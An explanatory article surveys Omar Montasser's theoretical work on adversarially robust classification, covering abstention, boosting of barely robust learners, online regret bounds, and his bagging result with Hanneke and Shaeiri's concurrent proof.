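Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simplified method on EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters. They trained on 56,000 images of eight lower-case letters and used two test sets of 48,000 images each. Half of each test set was ordinary lower-case letters. The other half of the natural test set was capitals. For the other half of the adversarial test set, they took one misclassified image of each letter and made 3,000 near-copies of it, changing a single pixel by at most 4 steps out of 256.

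The simplified method trains a second classifier to tell training images from test images and rejects any image that looks too much like a test image. In both tests, at a suitable threshold, it rejected few ordinary letters and misclassified few of the letters it accepted.

SelectiveNet, then a leading method for classifiers that abstain, did well on the capitals, rejecting 45.89% of that test set with an error rate of 0.81%. On the adversarial test set, it rejected 24.04% and had an error rate of 76.78%, because it decides what to reject without using the test set and so can't detect thousands of near-copies. The test was easy for a method that can detect them, and the authors presented the experiment only as a proof of concept. Montasser included a similar experiment in his thesis with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The classifier was trained to label the digits 0 to 5 as even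 or odd, then tested on 0 to 9.

Other researchers have built on this model. In *Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention*, Montasser (2026) describes a 2023 model by Goel and colleagues as the online version of the original model, with test inputs arriving one at a time. He also cites a 2026 proof that the original is equivalent to a model in which the learner may refuse a whole test set that looks too different from the training data.

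### With Blum and others: boosting robustness

Training methods often produce a classifier that is accurate on ordinary inputs but robust on only a small share of them. In *Boosting Barely Robust Learners* (2022), Blum, Montasser, Greg Shakhnarovich and Hongyang Zhang asked whether combining several such classifiers could produce one that is robust almost everywhere.

They define a barely robust learner as one that, with high probability, outputs a classifier with small ordinary error that gives a constant answer around at least a fraction β of inputs. "Around" an input x means on all the original inputs that share an altered version with x. If the adversary can move an input up to a distance γ, these are the inputs within 2γ of x.

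The redness classifier shows why the distance doubles. Its threshold is 0.50, and the adversary can change a photograph's average redness by up to 0.05. If a photograph arrives with redness 0.53, the original had redness between 0.48 and 0.58. The classifier's answer changes within that range, so it should abstain. If the photograph arrives with redness 0.57, the original was between 0.52 and 0.62, and the answer is "stop sign" throughout. The classifier can avoid abstaining under every possible alteration only if the photograph's original redness is more than about 0.10 from the threshold.

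The algorithm, β-RoBoost, uses this abstaining rule. It trains a classifier, keeps only the training examples on which an adversary could make that classifier abstain, and trains another classifier on those. It repeats this for ln(2/ε)/β rounds. At test time, it outputs the prediction of the first classifier that doesn't abstain.

Each round protects at least a share β of the inputs that were still unprotected. To go from 10% robustness to 90%, the algorithm needs 30 rounds. In every round, the barely robust learner's ordinary error must be at most βε/2, or 0.5% here. Combining the algorithm with standard boosting relaxes this limit to β/6, or about 1.7%.

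Blum and colleagues proved that the larger distance is necessary when β is at most 1/2. Their example is the class from the 2019 paper in which pairs of signs share an altered picture. No learner can robustly learn this class, but one that labels the shared pictures at random is still right on every original and robust on half of them on average. Conversely, any good robust learner can be turned into a barely robust one for the larger distance, so the two tasks are equivalent.

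For neural networks, they suggested training at radius 2γ, keeping the examples on which the network isn't robust at that radius, and training the next network on those. This works only if the training method keeps making progress on the examples that earlier networks failed on, which the theory assumes. The first version of the paper left this to future experiments, but the thesis version adds simple experiments and an appendix with Python code.

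Blum was also a co-author on three other papers:

- *A Theory of PAC Learnability under Transformation Invariances* (NeurIPS 2022), with Han Shao, concerns learning when certain changes to an input, such as rotating a picture, leave its label the same.
- *Strategic Classification under Unknown Personalized Manipulation* (NeurIPS 2023), also with Shao, concerns people who change their own data to get a better decision, when the learner doesn't know what each person can change.
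- *Agnostic Multi-Robust Learning Using ERM* (AISTATS 2024), with Saba Ahmadi and Kevin Stangl, contributed to the thesis chapter on reductions. That chapter extends the 2020 work to the agnostic setting, but the new reduction needs an ordinary learner that minimises training errors.

### How the thesis connects the papers

The thesis draws on the 2019 paper and eight of these eleven papers. It leaves out the papers on transformation invariances and strategic classification, and a COLT 2020 paper with Pritish Kamath and Srebro on approximate versions of two measures of how well linear methods can represent a class.

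Montasser begins with what is learnable at all, covering the 2019 paper and the optimal learner. The middle chapters examine what a learner can do with more practical tools, such as a barely robust algorithm, an ordinary algorithm or an attack. In the last two research chapters, the learner can see the test inputs in advance.

Montasser gives a practical reason for studying general perturbation sets and different kinds of access to them. He wants systems to resist any change that people wouldn't notice, but nobody can describe the set of such changes exactly. A learner that needs only an attack procedure doesn't require that description. He calls his results "first steps" towards systems that are robust in this broader sense.

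## What has he done since the doctorate?

Montasser's main result since leaving TTIC comes from a paper he wrote alone at Yale in August 2026. He proved that in the realizable setting, robust learning needs at most a constant factor more data than ordinary learning, and that a simple majority vote is enough to achieve this. Before that, he worked with several new co-authors on related problems.

### Berkeley and the early Yale papers

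At Berkeley, he studied multi-distribution learning, where the goal is to find one classifier that does well on several distributions at once, such as scans from several hospitals. *Derandomizing Multi-Distribution Learning* (NeurIPS 2024), which he wrote with Kasper Green Larsen and Nikita Zhivotovskiy, is about replacing a classifier that makes random choices with a deterministic one. In a second NeurIPS 2024 paper, with Han Shao and Emmanuel Abbe, he returned to transformation invariances, this time for test data from a different distribution than the training data.

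On his website, Montasser says he is particularly interested in adversarial examples and distribution shift, and invites PhD students to join his group at Yale. TTIC's profile of him also mentions online learning. In online classification, inputs arrive one at a time, and the learner labels each one before finding out the correct label. The learner's regret is the number of mistakes it makes beyond those of the best classifier in the class.

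The redness thresholds are easy to learn from random examples, but an online adversary can force endless mistakes. It keeps choosing a redness between the reddest example known not to be a stop sign and the least red known stop sign, then declares the learner's answer wrong, which still leaves some threshold that fits all the labels.

*Beyond Worst-Case Online Classification* (Montasser, Shetty and Zhivotovskiy, 2025) compares the learner with a weaker benchmark. The learner still labels only the input it receives, but the best classifier in the class is now counted as wrong if it errs anywhere within distance γ of that input. The adversary's strategy soon stops working, because no threshold can avoid such errors once the gap between inputs known to have opposite labels is narrower than 2γ.

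Over T rounds, the regret against this rival is at most

√( T·d·log(eC/d) ),

where C is the number of balls of radius γ needed to cover all the inputs. For redness with γ = 0.05, ten balls are enough, so the regret over 10,000 photographs is at most about 182. With γ = 0.005 it rises only to about 237, whereas the classical bound for the perceptron, an early algorithm for linear separators, grows in proportion to 1/γ. The three authors also showed that some classes really do need this much regret. They proved similar bounds for rivals that must withstand random noise or give confident answers.

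### Bagging

The 2019 learner may need an amount of data exponential in d, and it takes far too much computation to run. Montasser and his co-authors had suggested then that practitioners try bagging, a method that Leo Breiman introduced in 1996. Seven years later, Montasser proved that a version of bagging is a robust learner in its own right. With n training photographs, it works as follows:

1. Choose a number t at random between n/4 and n − 1, and keep only the first t photographs.
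2. Draw t photographs from these at random, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all. This is a bootstrap sample.
3. Run RERM on the bootstrap sample and keep the classifier it returns.
4. Repeat these steps N times, where N is of order d* + log(1/δ), and output the majority vote of the N classifiers.

In the realizable setting, for any perturbation set, the vote's robust risk is at most a constant times

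(d + log(1/δ)) / n

with probability at least 1 − δ. Ordinary learning already requires this much data, so nobody can improve the bound by more than a constant factor. Under the 2019 bound, raising d from 10 to 11 can more than double the main term, from 20,470 to 45,045. Under the new one it adds a tenth.

| | 2019 learner | Bagging |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples for robust risk ε | d·d*/ε, up to logarithms | (d + log(1/δ))/ε |
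| Calls to RERM | n^d | d* + log(1/δ) |
| Other computation | n^(d·d*) | d*·n |
| Can the main steps run in parallel? | no, because boosting is sequential | yes |

All the entries omit constant factors. For d = 10 and 1,000 photographs, bagging replaces the 2019 learner's 10^30 calls with on the order of 2,047 at worst, and on the order of 10 for a class where d* equals d, such as linear separators.

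The constants in the proof multiply to at least several thousand, so for d = 10 the theorem guarantees nothing until n reaches the tens of thousands. It's best read as a statement about how the amount of data needed grows.

The theorem also improves on earlier bounds. When no input has more than k altered versions, bagging removes a factor of log k from the earlier bound for a single RERM. It also removes the dependence on the number of input coordinates from the bound of Ashtiani and colleagues, without needing their easier comparison.

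Montasser disclosed that he used ChatGPT Pro and Codex while developing several of the ideas and proofs, and for some of the writing.

### Why the vote works when one RERM fails

A single run of RERM can leave a sizeable share of photographs open to attack, however much data it has. The adversary looks at the finished classifier and picks an altered version of a photograph that fools it, but that version may not fool a classifier that RERM trained on other photographs. Bagging works because few photographs have an altered version that fools most of the classifiers.

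Montasser's proof starts with a weaker adversary that must choose one altered version of every photograph before the learner draws its training data. Robust learning against this adversary is ordinary learning on the chosen versions. RERM makes no training errors on them, because it labels every version of its training photographs correctly. By the classical theory, it therefore mislabels about a d/n share of the chosen versions on average, up to a logarithmic factor.

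This holds for any choice the adversary commits to, including picking, for each photograph, the version that fools the largest share of possible runs. Suppose this share averages 2% over all photographs. Then at most 4% of photographs can have a version that fools half the runs or more, since otherwise the average would be above 2%. A majority vote over all possible runs is therefore robustly right on at least 96% of photographs. The real adversary gains nothing by waiting, because this vote doesn't depend on which training set the learner drew.

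To remove the logarithmic factor, Montasser used a recent theorem about the square of the share of runs that are wrong.

#### From all possible runs to one training set

The learner has only one training set, so it uses bootstrap samples from that set in place of fresh ones. The proof checks how well this works by leaving out one photograph, training classifiers on bootstrap samples of the other n − 1, and testing their vote on the one left out.

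A bootstrap sample from all n photographs misses any given photograph at least 37% of the time, and it is then a bootstrap sample of the others. When the sample includes the photograph, RERM gets all its versions right. Leaving the photograph out can therefore multiply the share of runs that get a version wrong by at most e, or about 2.7. The 2% in the example becomes at most 5.4%, which is still of order d/n.

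This argument bounds the average robust risk over training sets. The random prefixes in step 1 turn that bound into a guarantee that holds with probability 1 − δ.

A vote over all possible bootstrap samples would still take about n^n runs, but the proof leaves enough slack for the learner to sample them instead. For all but a fraction of order d/n of photographs, at least three quarters of the full vote is correct on every altered version. With N of order d* + log(1/δ), the sampled share of correct votes is within 1/8 of the full share on every possible input, so at least 5/8 of the sampled votes are still correct for those photographs.

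The dual dimension d* affects only the number of runs here. In 2019 it also multiplied the amount of data needed, because the compression argument included the training examples used to produce each voter.

### Why fewer than d* calls are not enough

In ordinary learning, a majority vote of three runs on separate samples needs at most a constant factor more data than the best possible method. Montasser proved that in robust learning, no fixed number of calls to RERM is enough in general. For every d, every sample size and every learner that makes fewer than 2^(d+1) − 1 calls to RERM, he constructed a class of VC dimension d and a realizable distribution on which the learner's robust risk exceeds 1/5 with probability at least 1/3. This number of calls is the class's dual dimension d*, which is as large as it can be for a class of VC dimension d. The result holds even if the learner is improper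 or makes random choices.

He chooses the class after fixing the learner and the sample size, and the learner can access the class only through RERM. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to a learner that is given the whole class from the start, such as the optimal learner of 2022.

The smallest case has d = 1 and d* = 3, so the learner may make two calls. Suppose RERM returns classifiers A and B, and neither is perfect. The class then contains a pair of altered pictures with these labels:

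| Picture | A | B | Every other classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered stop sign | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Altered picture of another sign | −1 | +1 | −1 |

A and B each give both pictures the same label, so no combination of A and B can tell the pictures apart. The construction includes many shuffled copies of such pairs, and the test photograph almost always comes from a copy that wasn't in the training data. The learner can only guess, and it is wrong about half the time.

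A third classifier would resolve this. In this class, at most one classifier mislabels any given altered picture, so a majority vote of any three is right on every altered picture. For general d, up to 2^d − 1 classifiers can mislabel the same picture, and it takes d* different voters to outvote them.

More data doesn't help because the class grows with the sample size. For d = 1 and only ten training examples, it contains 3,000^11 classifiers, or about 10^38. So many of them fit the training data that RERM is unlikely to return the perfect one. Nobody would meet such a class in practice, but it shows that bagging, or any other method that relies on RERM in this way, needs at least d* calls in general, and a better analysis couldn't lower that number.

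### Hanneke and Shaeiri's independent result

Montasser's longtime co-author Hanneke, working with Amirreza Shaeiri at Purdue, reached the same realizable rate by a different method in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (September 2026).

Their method, binomial bagging, tosses a coin to keep or drop each training photograph, then runs RERM on those kept. The exact version takes a vote over all 2^n possible subsets. In the proof, they leave out each photograph in turn and let q be the number of photographs on which the vote based on the others fails. For each of these, they fix one altered version that fools the vote.

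- Each of the q versions fools at least half of the runs that omitted its photograph, which is at least a quarter of all runs. It follows that at least 1/16 of all runs are wrong on q/5 or more of these versions.
- A class of VC dimension d can produce at most about (eq/d)^d different patterns of right and wrong answers on q pictures. Some single pattern with at least q/5 errors must therefore come from a large share of the runs.
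- A run can be wrong on a version only if it omitted the original photograph. All the runs with that pattern must have omitted the same q/5 photographs, and only a fraction 2^(−q/5) of runs do so.

These facts contradict each other unless q is at most 60d. For d = 10, the vote fails on at most 600 of the left-out photographs, whatever the size of the training set. With 100,000 photographs, the average robust risk is therefore at most about 0.6%, with all constants included. The exact vote is impossible to compute, and the number of runs a sampled version needs again depends on d*.

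#### The agnostic setting

For the case where no classifier in the class is perfect, Montasser combined bagging with the boosting method from 2019. The resulting learner's robust risk is within about √(d·log²n / n) of the best classifier's, ignoring the term for δ. With 100,000 examples, the logarithm makes this bound about 11.5 times larger than √(d/n).

Hanneke and Shaeiri removed the logarithm. If R* is the best classifier's robust risk, their learner exceeds it by at most a constant times

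√( R*·(d + log(1/δ))/n ) + (d + log(1/δ))/n.

This bound also improves when the best classifier is nearly perfect, and it becomes the realizable bound when R* = 0. A fixed majority rule is too crude for this result because it ignores how close each vote was. Hanneke and Shaeiri instead use the share of votes as a score and choose the cut-off using held-out examples.

#### Who obtained what first

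Hanneke and Shaeiri describe the two papers as concurrent and independent. They say that Montasser obtained the realizable result "slightly earlier", but that they had established all their own results before his preprint became public. They credit him with the lower bound on RERM calls, while the agnostic rate without logarithms is their own result.

They also found proper robust learners for classes with a finite projection number. This number is the smallest k ≥ 2 such that, for any collection of classifiers from the class, some member of the class agrees with their majority vote wherever fewer than a fraction 1/k of them dissent. These learners need only about (k·d·log k + log(1/δ))/ε examples. The 2019 class that no proper learner can robustly learn must therefore have an infinite projection number.

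### Which questions are still open

The theorem answers the main question from 2019 about data by showing that an amount linear in d is enough. It also settles the third of three conjectures that Montasser and colleagues made in 2022, that their complexity measure D_U(H) is at most a constant times the VC dimension.

The first conjecture is still open, according to Hanneke and Shaeiri. It says that the full-degree dimension determines how much data robust learning needs for each particular class and perturbation set. The new bounds don't answer this because they cover the worst perturbation set, and a particular one may need much less data. The second conjecture says that the robust shattering dimension can stay bounded while D_U(H) grows without limit. Neither 2026 paper reports it as solved.

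Neither paper tests bagging on real data. Both theorems assume that RERM finds the exact minimum, and adversarial training only approximates it. The VC dimension of a large neural network is also typically at least comparable to its number of weights. That number often exceeds the number of training images, and when it does, the bounds guarantee nothing. Hanneke and Shaeiri leave for future work whether a vote among adversarially trained networks would improve robustness on new data, or reduce the drop in robust accuracy that tends to occur when adversarial training goes on too long.
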